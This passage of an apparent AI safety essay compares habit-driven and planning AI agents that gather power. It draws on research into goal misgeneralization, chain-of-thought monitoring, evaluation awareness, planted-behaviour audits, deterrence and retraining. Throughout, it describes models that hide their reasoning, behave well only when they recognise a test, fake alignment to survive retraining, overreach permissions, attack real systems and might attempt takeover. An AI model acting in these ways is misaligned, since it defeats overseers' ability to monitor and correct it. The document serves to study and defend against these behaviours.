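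Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. The agent still acts capably in the new setting, but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. They distinguish this from capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. They consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a capable one can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes.

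This behaviour does not require planning. The agent was a network that turned each screen image into a move in one pass. Langosco and colleagues note that goals can misgeneralize in systems that have not learned to optimise anything internally. They did not test whether this agent had learned to plan, as the Sokoban network had, so the experiment does not prove that the behaviour was pure habit.

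Another of their experiments comes closer to showing a habit. They trained an agent on a game in which it runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end. Training also produced a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come, and its estimates were highest when the agent stood next to the wall. The researchers then made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it ran through and kept going right, past the spot where the critic's estimates had been highest.

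### Whether broader training helps

Thorstad replies that mistakes like this become rarer and milder as systems grow more capable and are exposed to a wider range of environments, much as they do in people. He adds that no known example of misgeneralization is nearly severe enough to cause a catastrophe.

The coin experiments partly support him. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going to the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

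But variety only helped when it separated the coin from the end of the level. The original agent had already trained on a huge number of levels with different obstacles and layouts, and it still ran past the coin. Langosco and colleagues treat varied training as a precondition for the problem, because agents that train on too few levels tend to memorise sequences of moves that fail in any new setting. Varying only other features of the levels can therefore make a habit more robust without making it more appropriate.

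Practice on a hundred different cloud systems might teach the server agent to find the request form on a system it has never seen. It would not teach the agent when not to ask, because a needless request, unlike a missed coin, does not reduce its reward unless the company adds a penalty.

More recent evidence suggests that broad training alone does not prevent overreach. The language models that Yang and colleagues tested had all trained on vast amounts of text, yet several often chose stronger tools than their tasks required. The large gap between DeepSeek-v3.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet on infrastructure tasks also suggests that something other than breadth matters. Still, choosing too strong a tool is far less extreme than hoarding access at the expense of the task, and the tests did not trace the choice to training, so they do not refute Thorstad's point about degree.

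### What planning adds

Go is a rare case where we can measure directly how much planning adds to learned habits, because the same program can play with or without its search. Like its predecessor AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero combines a learned network with a tree search. Without the search, it plays the move the network rates highest.

In 2017, its developer DeepMind put the full program at a little under 5,200 points on the Elo scale and the network alone at a little over 3,000. On that scale, a player who is d points weaker than an opponent can expect to score

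1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

per game. With a gap of more than 2,000 points, the network alone should win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program. Yet it was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion two years earlier. A learned response can be very good indeed and still be hopeless against the same response combined with planning.

Some of the network's skill also came from planning. During training, AlphaGo Zero played against itself using search, and the network learned to predict the moves the search would choose. So the comparison measures what planning during play adds to what the network had already learned from planning during training.

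It does not measure how either version would cope with new rules. If the rules changed so that the player with *less* territory won, the network alone would go on taking territory, which is a small example of the second kind of failure. The full program would do better only if someone gave its search the new rule, and even then only near the end of the game, where it can look ahead to the result. Earlier, it would rely on the network's judgement of positions, which would still favour territory. If nobody gave the program the new rule, planning would make it do worse than the network alone, because it would take territory more skilfully.

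Planning helps in a new situation only as far as the planner understands the situation correctly. A deliberate server agent that doesn't know about the new approval system will plan for the old one. Unlike the reflexive agent, it can read the announcement and change its plan, as long as its aims and predictions are not out of date.

### Mistakes that point in different directions

A long plan also requires an agent to keep to it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the errors into two parts:

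Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its behaviour differs from one attempt to the next. The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 if its mistakes are almost entirely inconsistent.

The inconsistent share of models' errors rose as they reasoned for longer or took more actions, on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question had less consistent errors than shorter ones, though accuracy was similar. Giving models a larger reasoning budget usually reduced the inconsistency slightly, but by much less than naturally long reasoning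 increased it.

Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but not on the hardest. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues take this as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a system pursuing a goal it was not trained to pursue. They imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

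Long dangerous plans face a serious obstacle if an agent can lose track of what it is doing at any step. Suppose a takeover takes 200 steps and the agent has a 2% chance of losing track at each one. It would finish less than 2% of the time. If it corrected nine out of ten of these errors, it would finish about 67% of the time. Success therefore depends mostly on error correction, which a planner can do by comparing its progress with its aim. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts made answers more consistent, but they note that an agent often can't do this in the real world because it can't undo its actions.

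The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the measure describes the mix of errors rather than their number. A model that rarely errs can score as highly incoherent, and a broken model that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent. The number of errors matters for the takeover argument because any kind of error can ruin a plan. If later models make fewer errors, they will finish more long plans, even if the remaining errors are mostly inconsistent. The models in the study date from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about how many errors today's models make.

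Sohl-Dickstein, the study's senior author, replied that inconsistent errors would still be much better, because a model that strayed from its training would not pursue the same wrong goal across copies or over time. He also argued that a scheming model would count as consistent, since it would keep producing an outcome that people did not want. That is true if the test gives the model a chance to act on its scheme. On a chemistry question, a scheming model might have no reason to do anything but answer, so its mistakes would look like any other model's.

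The finding about long reasoning has also drawn criticism. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. The inconsistency would then come from the questions rather than the models. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure groups together models that lose track of an instruction, models that never check for a danger, and models whose values are wrong. Its author expects the first to be the most common, and proposes repeating the instruction just before the decision to see whether the error disappears. If that is right, then at the start of a long job the server agent might obey an instruction to ask for as little as possible, but fall back on its habit as it loses track of the instruction.

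The main difficulty with reflexive power-seeking is that inconsistent errors can still all add to an agent's power. Suppose the server agent does the same job 30 times and makes a needless request in 6 of them. If a needless request counts as an error of 1, the total error is 0.2, of which 0.04 is bias and 0.16 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 80%. Every error is still a request for more access, and none cancels out another, so the high error-incoherence doesn't show that the agent has no particular tendency. The study gives some reason to doubt that agents will carry out long plans, but very little to doubt that small gains will accumulate.

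Hägele and colleagues also make an exception for badly specified training objectives, where they worry that consistent errors will come to dominate as models improve. They believe the objectives for their own tasks matched what people wanted. The exception covers the server agent, because a reward that counts finished jobs and ignores permissions is badly specified.

### What a habit could contribute to a takeover

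A server agent's ordinary work includes most of the actions that a takeover would need. It copies large files to new machines when the company expands, deletes logs when a disk is full, and switches off backups during a migration. It could learn each of these as a habit, and each would work as well in a takeover as in ordinary work. The agent could also gain the wide access these actions require out of habit.

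Nothing makes the habits occur together in the order a takeover requires. An agent with 200 habits could string them into about 10²³ different sequences of ten. Almost all of these are useless, and the agent would need to predict results to find the few that aren't. Training links some habits so that finishing one step triggers the next, but it links them in orders that complete jobs. A takeover also provokes responses that no job does. For example, if an engineer disconnects a machine in the middle of the night, the agent may have no habit for responding, or its habit may be to reconnect the machine and alert the engineer.

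An agent with more habits will face fewer situations that none of them fit, which makes its gradual accumulation of power more robust. For takeover, which habits it has matters more than how many. An agent trained on long and varied projects may learn habits of predicting what each option would lead to and dropping an approach that isn't working. Together these habits count as planning by Carlsmith's test, so the argument that habits can't carry out a takeover doesn't apply to such an agent.

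Someone other than the agent could also do the planning. Suppose the server agent copies files whenever a job ticket describes them as a backup, and deletes logs whenever a ticket reports a full disk. An intruder who knows this can write the tickets in the order required for a takeover.

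## Which kind is easier to detect

An engineer who suspects that the server agent is gathering power can read what it writes before it acts, or count its actions. Reading works better if the agent is deliberate, because its plan may appear in the text. A reflexive agent repeats the same act out of habit, whether or not anyone is watching, so counting is the better way to detect it.

### Reading the reasoning

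To copy itself to a machine the company doesn't control, the deliberate server agent would have to find and pay for the machine, move a very large file and keep the transfer out of the logs. It would probably have to work through much of this in its chain of thought, where an engineer or a second model could read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" among the phrases that have revealed models' misbehavior.

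A model may write out its reasoning because it can't do the task otherwise, or just because it tends to. The tendency could fade if the model learned that someone was reading, or if training penalised long reasoning. But according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, reading the reasoning should stay useful on tasks too hard to do without writing it out, and a takeover is presumably one of them.

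*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) requires incriminating reasoning to be readable only when a harmful action needs reasoning, and a needless permission request doesn't need any. The reflexive agent may write nothing before its request, or it may write that it wants access to the whole disk in case the log files have moved. A careful engineer might give the same reason, so the request could pass for the kind of innocent mistake that Turner described.

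The agent might still mention that it was inclined to ask anyway, but experiments suggest that models don't reliably state what drove their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints, such as a remark that the user favours a particular answer. Over 41,832 runs, the share of hint-changed answers for which a model's reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An earlier experiment of the same design found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

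These rates are rough. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates also depend on which text is searched. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a company that keeps only its agent's final messages will miss many acknowledgements.

How often a model mentions an influence also depends on the kind of influence. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful hints less than 2% of the time. If habits work similarly, the reflexive server agent is unlikely to mention its habit, because wider access normally looks helpful. It may be even less likely to mention a habit than a hint, because a habit is in the network's weights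 rather than the prompt, and the agent may not be able to tell that it has one.

A model that leaves out a hint might also leave out a motive, so these results also weaken the case for reading plans. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found monitoring failures on hard prediction tasks even when the model needed its chain of thought to get the answer. They argue that dividing reasoning into necessary and unnecessary is too crude, and propose four levels of necessity instead. A server agent might have to write out how to transfer a file but not why it wants to. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

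### Counting requests

Counting doesn't require the agent to explain itself. As an illustration, suppose that an agent without the habit makes a needless request in 5% of its decisions, through honest misjudgement, and that the habit raises this to 7%. The engineer wants at most a 5% chance of accusing a harmless agent and an 80% chance of catching one with the habit. The number of decisions needed is approximately

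n = [(1.645·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the innocent rate, p₁ is the rate with the habit, and 1.645 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. If p₀ is 0.05 and p₁ is 0.07, n is about 820.

In 820 decisions, a harmless agent would make 41 needless requests on average, and one with the habit would make about 57. The engineer would raise the alarm at 52. If a company's agents do 10,000 jobs a day and make one such decision per job, they reach 820 decisions in about two hours. A weaker habit that raised the rate to only 5.5% would take about 12,000 decisions to detect, or a little over a day.

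The calculation assumes that someone can tell a needless request from a necessary one and that decisions are independent, which they are not if the agent encounters the same broken service fifty times in an hour. Above all, it assumes that the engineer knows the innocent rate. If harder jobs had raised that rate to 7%, the same test would flag a harmless agent 80% of the time.

Real rates do vary this much. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 used a needlessly powerful tool in 3.1% of healthcare tasks and 17.7% of media tasks. If a company moved such an agent from a hospital's systems to a broadcaster's, the rate could rise by far more than two percentage points without any change in the agent.

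The engineer could estimate the innocent rate by giving the same jobs to an agent known to lack the habit. This would take about 1,740 decisions from each agent, but a suitable agent may be hard to find. *FORTIS* found similar patterns of overreach across model families and kinds of work, and calls overreach a structural tendency of current models. If every available agent has the habit, comparing their rates will not reveal it. The company would then have to find out what each job needed, for example by rerunning a sample of jobs with fewer permissions.

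### Waiting for a rare act

A deliberate agent might go a long time without doing anything worth counting. For a second illustration, suppose it tries to copy itself to an outside machine once in 100,000 runs. The chance of seeing at least one attempt in n runs is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

The chance of seeing at least one attempt reaches 95% at about 300,000 runs. The calculation assumes that runs are independent, that the agent acts as often in tests as in real use, and that the examiner recognises any attempt they see. It also assumes that a harmless agent would never try to copy itself to an outside machine, because it has no reason to. One attempt is therefore enough to show power-seeking, whereas a single needless permission request is almost no evidence of it.

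A large developer can examine this many runs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) checked about 700,000 samples of real ChatGPT traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. They assumed that they would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times. On that basis, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, they calculated that they could detect misbehaviour that occurs in about one in 35,000 samples (0.00286%). Misbehaviour that occurs once in 100,000 samples would appear seven times on average, and would have only about a one-in-six chance of appearing ten times or more. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

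Their method did better with odd behavior that was common. Before a release, they take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Looking back, they found that this would have exposed "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 before its release. The model was using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Nobody has shown that this was a habit, but a reflexive system might produce this kind of small, repeated act. Estimating how often it happens was harder. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

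The gap between 820 decisions and 300,000 runs comes mostly from the rates chosen for the two illustrations. A planner that made a needless request in an extra 2% of decisions would be as easy to detect as the habit, while a habit with a very rare trigger could take as long to find as the planner. The more basic difference is that a planner can change how often it makes such requests when it thinks someone is testing it.

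### Whether the agent can recognise a test

If the planner recognised 90% of tests and behaved well in those, it would act only once in a million test runs, and the examiner would need about 3 million runs to detect it. If it recognised every test, no number of runs would be enough. A purely reflexive agent doesn't hold back when it is being tested, which is one reason to agree with Redwood Research that rote behaviour is more noticeable.

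Models sometimes notice that they are being tested, and this can become more common during training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) revisits a finding from a September 2025 study of OpenAI's o3 model by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. In some alignment tests, which check for misbehaviour, o3 wrote that it was being tested for alignment. The share of tests in which it did this rose from 2% to 20.6% during training meant only to improve its abilities. This training came before any safety training and did not include alignment tests.

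One of the tests provides weak evidence of deliberation. The model learned that scoring above a threshold would block its release, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Over training, the model reasoned more about evaluation in this version of the test, but not in a version where scoring *below* the threshold would block release. A habit of remarking on tests should have grown in both versions, unless the habit was tied to that incentive.

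A model can also recognise that it is being tested without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK's AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 identified them 45.5% of the time, yet spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An engineer who tracked only the mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

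*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) directly measured how well 12 models recognise tests by showing them 746 records of tests and real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. The models were asked to make this judgement, so the scores don't measure whether a model thinks about the question while working or changes its behaviour.

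More realistic tests help detect a planner that behaves well when it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it identified at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. In tests for scheming, it wrote about being tested for alignment 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real use. But a realistic chat gives a planner little opportunity to seize power, and simulating an agent's work is harder because its tools depend on the state of outside systems. The simulation also has to be large enough to include the rare occasions when the planner would act.

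However, a model that behaves differently in tests is not necessarily planning. An exam-like format could trigger careful behaviour just as the start of a job triggers a permission request. The server agent might have learned to request less access whenever a task looks like a test, without intending to mislead anyone. Its habit would then be as hard to find in tests as a planner's intentions. The company could still find the habit in its ordinary access logs if it had deployed the agent and was counting the agent's requests.

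Better behaviour after training can be ambiguous for a similar reason. In a test where o3 could falsify a log, bad actions fell from 95.2% late in its capabilities training to 0.7% at release, and reasoning about oversight and rewards fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI says the model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or may have learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight and rewards. OpenAI says it is still working on a way to tell which.

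### Searching for planted behaviour

Researchers can test their detection methods by planting a behaviour in a model and asking others to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such exercises from 2025. In one, three of four human teams found a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the reward. In the other, teams that could only converse with the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming. Both exercises are closer to a search for deliberate power-seeking than for the reflexive kind, because the models with planted behaviours had something to conceal.

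*AuditBench* covers a wider range of behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which uses another model to write varied openings for the target to continue.

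The investigator reliably found behaviours that appeared in ordinary answers, such as flattery and self-promotion, just by talking to the model. It rarely found one that appeared only when the user was a researcher at Anthropic. This supports the view that frequent behaviours are easy to detect, and shows that a narrow trigger can hide a behaviour.

The investigator's success rate varied widely with the training method. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in only 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and had stronger training against confessing. The server agent's habit also comes from practice rather than from documents, so the hardest group may better indicate how easy that habit is to detect, although nobody has trained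 the server agent to deny it. None of the 14 behaviours was gathering access, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

One tool, which supplied records of the model's behaviour in staged scenarios, made the investigator slightly worse overall, lowering its success rate to 30.9%. Many of the scenarios offered a high-stakes opportunity for sabotage. Investigators that read these records questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them asked about ideas taken from the records, such as self-preservation. An auditor of the server agent could make the same mistake by staging attempts to shut the agent down and never counting its permission requests.

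## Which kind is easier to deter and to train away

When an engineer finds that the server agent has been gathering power, the company can try to deter it from gathering more, for example by announcing audits, or it can retrain the agent. Deterrence should work better on a deliberate agent, because it acts on what it expects to happen. A reflexive agent should be easier to retrain, because it has no aim to protect and so no reason to resist. Both expectations have important exceptions.

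### When a takeover is worth attempting

Suppose a planner values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 10 and continued cooperation at 60. If it thinks its chance of success is p, an attempt is worth 100p + 10(1 − p). This is more than 60 when

p > (60 − 10) / (100 − 10) ≈ 0.56

So the planner cooperates unless it thinks p, its chance of success, is above 56%. If the company raises the value of cooperating to 80, perhaps by giving the system more of what it wants, that threshold rises to 78%. Making failure worse has a smaller effect here. Cutting the value of failure from 10 to 0 raises the original threshold only to 60%. Better security would lower p.

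This simplifies Carlsmith's fuller list of incentives. He calls such measures option control, because they change the options a system faces, and uses motivation control for changing what the system wants. He thinks researchers have concentrated too much on extreme versions of each, such as making a system that people could trust with any amount of power. Societies use both approaches to prevent crime, by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong.

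None of these numbers affect a pure habit, so the reflexive server agent keeps filing requests until someone retrains it. The company can still contain the agent by limiting what the form grants. This removes the option whether or not the agent can tell that asking has become pointless.

### Paying for cooperation

One way to raise the value of cooperating is to pay for it. This could be very expensive. If a planner values resources in proportion to their amount and thinks it has an even chance of taking over the universe, only an offer of more than half the universe would keep it loyal. The research organisation Forethought, in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), therefore proposes training AI systems so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. Its example is a system that values wealth of w dollars at

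u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This value never exceeds 1, however rich such a system becomes, so a 50% chance of owning everything is worth about 0.5. If the system thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars, cooperating is worth 0.51 × u(x). That passes 0.5 when x is about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day when spread over time.

The deal works only if the system thinks it is more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully. If it put its chance of a successful rebellion at 52%, no sum would be enough. Forethought concedes that extremely powerful systems might be too confident to accept, and hopes to make deals with weaker ones first. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* also focuses on systems too weak to have a good chance of taking over, because a powerful system that always wants more might ignore the offer.

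Risk aversion can also go too far. Forethought compares a 51% chance of earning $394 with a 99% chance of stealing $10. Its example system cooperates, but a more risk-averse one, with 0.1 in place of 0.01 in the formula, would steal the $10 because the larger sum is worth too little extra to it to justify the lower odds. Training a planner to avoid one large gamble could therefore make it prefer many small, safe gains, which are the kind the reflexive agent accumulates.

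### When power is nearly absolute

Deterrence is weakest against a planner that is likely to win. At a 95% chance of success, the attempt in the first example is worth 95.5, so the company would have to make cooperating worth almost as much to the planner as ruling the world.

A result about instrumental convergence points the same way. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a larger set of lotteries, meaning outcomes with probabilities attached. The paper assumes that the agent maximises its expected utility but that nobody knows what it wants. Under several precise definitions of "larger", when such an agent chooses between two positions that can be ranked by power, it is more likely than not to choose the more powerful one.

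Often nobody can predict which of two positions an agent will prefer without knowing what it values. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets one of the other three at random. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one terrible prefers the first position, because ruling out the terrible outcome gives it a value of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and three worthless prefers the second, because raising the chance of the perfect outcome gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power avoids this problem.

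The problem disappears for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an expected-utility maximiser, whatever it wants, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Such an agent may accept large losses or risks to get it if it would otherwise have little influence. Instrumental convergence is therefore most useful for predicting behaviour when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which is also when the threat of failure deters it least. Tarsney thinks convergence may be of rather little use for prediction in a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other good things.

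He does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and he leaves open how likely an agent would be to seek power when its chances are poor and failure would leave it worse off. A company would most like to know about that case, because deterrence could work there. His theorems also concern agents that choose actions by their expected results, so they give no reason to think a habit would grow stronger as absolute power came within reach.

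Threats can even backfire against a planner that is certain to win. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a system that can either keep working, at the risk that people shut it down, or give up some reward once to confront them, which always succeeds. As an illustration, suppose the system earns 1 point a day and values each day's points 1% less than the previous day's. If people never shut it down, its future is worth 100 points. With a 1% chance of shutdown each day, its future is worth about 50, so it would give up as many as 50 points to remove the risk. With a 5% chance, it would give up about 83. An auditor who shuts down more agents thus gives a sufficiently powerful planner more reason to get rid of the auditor. However, even a powerful planner is fairly easy to deter if it has a short horizon. If it valued each day's points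 10% less than the previous day's, it would give up less than 1 point to remove a 1% daily risk.

### Whether AI systems respond to payoffs

Most real systems probably combine habit and calculation, and *A very simple model of AI dealmaking*, an online post, offers a formula for such a mixture. The probability that a system takes action a is proportional to

π₀(a) · exp(β · U(a))

Here π₀(a) is the probability of action a from the system's learned tendencies alone, U(a) is how well the action serves the system's goal, and β is how strongly the system optimises for that goal. At β = 0 the system follows its tendencies regardless of U(a), and as β grows, U(a) increasingly determines which action it takes.

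Suppose learned tendencies alone would make the server agent ask for permissions on 80% of jobs. Asking is worth 0.2 more than not asking before a new penalty, and 0.3 less than not asking after it. An agent with β = 0 asks on 80% of jobs before and after the penalty. With β = 2, the rate falls from 86% to 69%, and with β = 20 it falls from over 99% to about 1%.

According to the post, a credible deal should also shift the learned tendencies themselves, because language models learn from text by people, who tend to keep their promises. This would slightly help the company, since a habit could then respond to a promise as a cue, without the model calculating what the promise is worth. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be for a habit of gathering power.

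An experiment with a shared-risk game suggests that current models can calculate a payoff and still ignore it. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool ended below 120, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's savings with a known probability. The group does best by contributing nothing when that probability is below one half and by reaching exactly 120 when it is above.

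Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could only lose them money. When asked separately, several models correctly identified the better-paying strategy and adjusted their answer as the risk changed, but their contributions hardly changed. When five scripted partners contributed nothing, putting the target out of reach, no model consistently kept its money, even though keeping it was the sensible choice.

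This looks like a habit in the sense used here, though Huynh and colleagues call it a "default" and apply the word only to behaviour, not to any reasoning behind it. The default they observed was generous, and a habit of gathering permissions might be more or less stubborn. Telling the models that only their own final payout counted reduced most of their contributions at zero risk, although only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to a full share at high risk. A company might therefore make an agent more responsive to penalties by giving it a clear goal, but Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) found in *SchemeArena* that an explicit long-term goal was the strongest driver of covert misbehaviour in five AI agents. They also found that monitoring only the agents' actions made several of them misbehave more.

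Deliberate behaviour can also be hard to change. Anthropic investigated cases in which its Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises that the models had been told were simulated. It reran the models from points within the original records and changed the evidence they saw. When it added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. As the evidence that its targets were real became clearer, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

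Mythos 5 was working through a long series of steps to complete its task, so this was not a reflex. Anthropic attributes it partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The attempt threshold assumes that a planner honestly estimates its chances of success and the consequences of failure. A planner that explains away every warning may be no easier to deter than a model acting out of habit.

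### Why retraining might fail

A habit does nothing to avoid retraining, but retraining can miss it if its trigger never comes up. Reinforcement learning adjusts what a network does in the situations it meets during training, and may also improve what it does in similar ones. The server agent's habit is easy to train away because every job triggers it. If the company retrains the agent on 10,000 jobs and penalises needless requests, it gets 10,000 chances to weaken the habit. If the trigger occurred on one job in 50,000, there would be only about an 18% chance of it coming up at all.

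Anthropic's investigation shows how a developer can miss a trigger. Before the incidents, its tests had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. Once Anthropic knew about this situation, it could test for it. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% means for real systems. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a held-out test, which may explain some of the improvement.

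A planner, by contrast, may have a reason to prevent its aims from changing. Tarsney gives the standard argument. If a system that wants as many paperclips as possible came to want as few as possible, the world would probably end up with fewer paperclips, which would be a disaster by the standards of its present aim. Such a system could therefore resort to deceptive alignment by behaving well until training is over. If the deliberate server agent files no needless requests while the company is retraining it, the penalty never applies, and its reason for gathering permissions may remain.

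This only works for a planner that cares about what happens after training and can recognise when it is in training. Suppose it recognises 99% of training jobs and gathers power in the rest. Over 10,000 jobs, it would gather power about 100 times and be penalised each time. The penalties might weaken its aim of gathering power, or they might just make it better at recognising training, since either change would prevent the next penalty.

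*Two Tales of AI Takeover* gave a reason for optimism, arguing that training tends to wear away lasting goals that earn no reward. A planner that hides its aim throughout training relies on such a goal. But its good behaviour during training is weak evidence that the goal is gone, because it would also behave well if it were still hiding the goal. OpenAI had the same difficulty interpreting o3's improvement.

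### What retraining has achieved

Undesirable habits may spread to other behaviour before anyone tries to remove them. Reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task, could plausibly spread this way. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to reward hack and a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking. Both scored 0% on the study's main test of misalignment. The study then used three tests of deception to look for subtler problems, and concluded that reward hacking causes some misaligned behaviour.

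*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to stop reward hacking from leading to broader misalignment by changing what a model believed about cheating. The researchers trained models on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They also set up 103 coding problems with faulty tests, which a model could pass by quitting before the tests ran or by copying in the expected answers. The documents did not prevent the broader misalignment.

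Neither study measured whether the models gathered power. But if power-seeking habits spread in a similar way, penalising the server agent's permission requests might still leave it tending to keep spare machines. The company would have to test for related behaviours as well as the one it first noticed.

The most encouraging results come from an attempt to automate this kind of repair. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 find ways to retrain small language models. They worked on ten failures, including deception, reward hacking and power-seeking, which here meant taking harmful actions or secretly acquiring things for an advantage the task did not call for. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. For each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap between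 the original model and a perfect score the method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The researchers combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score to uneven progress. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third would score 40%, compared with 57% under an ordinary average. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

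According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly worked in audits where another model staged longer conversations. But when the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. This would be expected if retraining mainly changes behaviour in situations like those it covers.

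For comparison, 28 human safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, but the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure, and the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. For power-seeking, 95% of the agents' methods trained the model to prefer the better of two answers. A further run, which accepted only more unusual ideas, did much better in the staged conversations, so the usual approach may not be the best.

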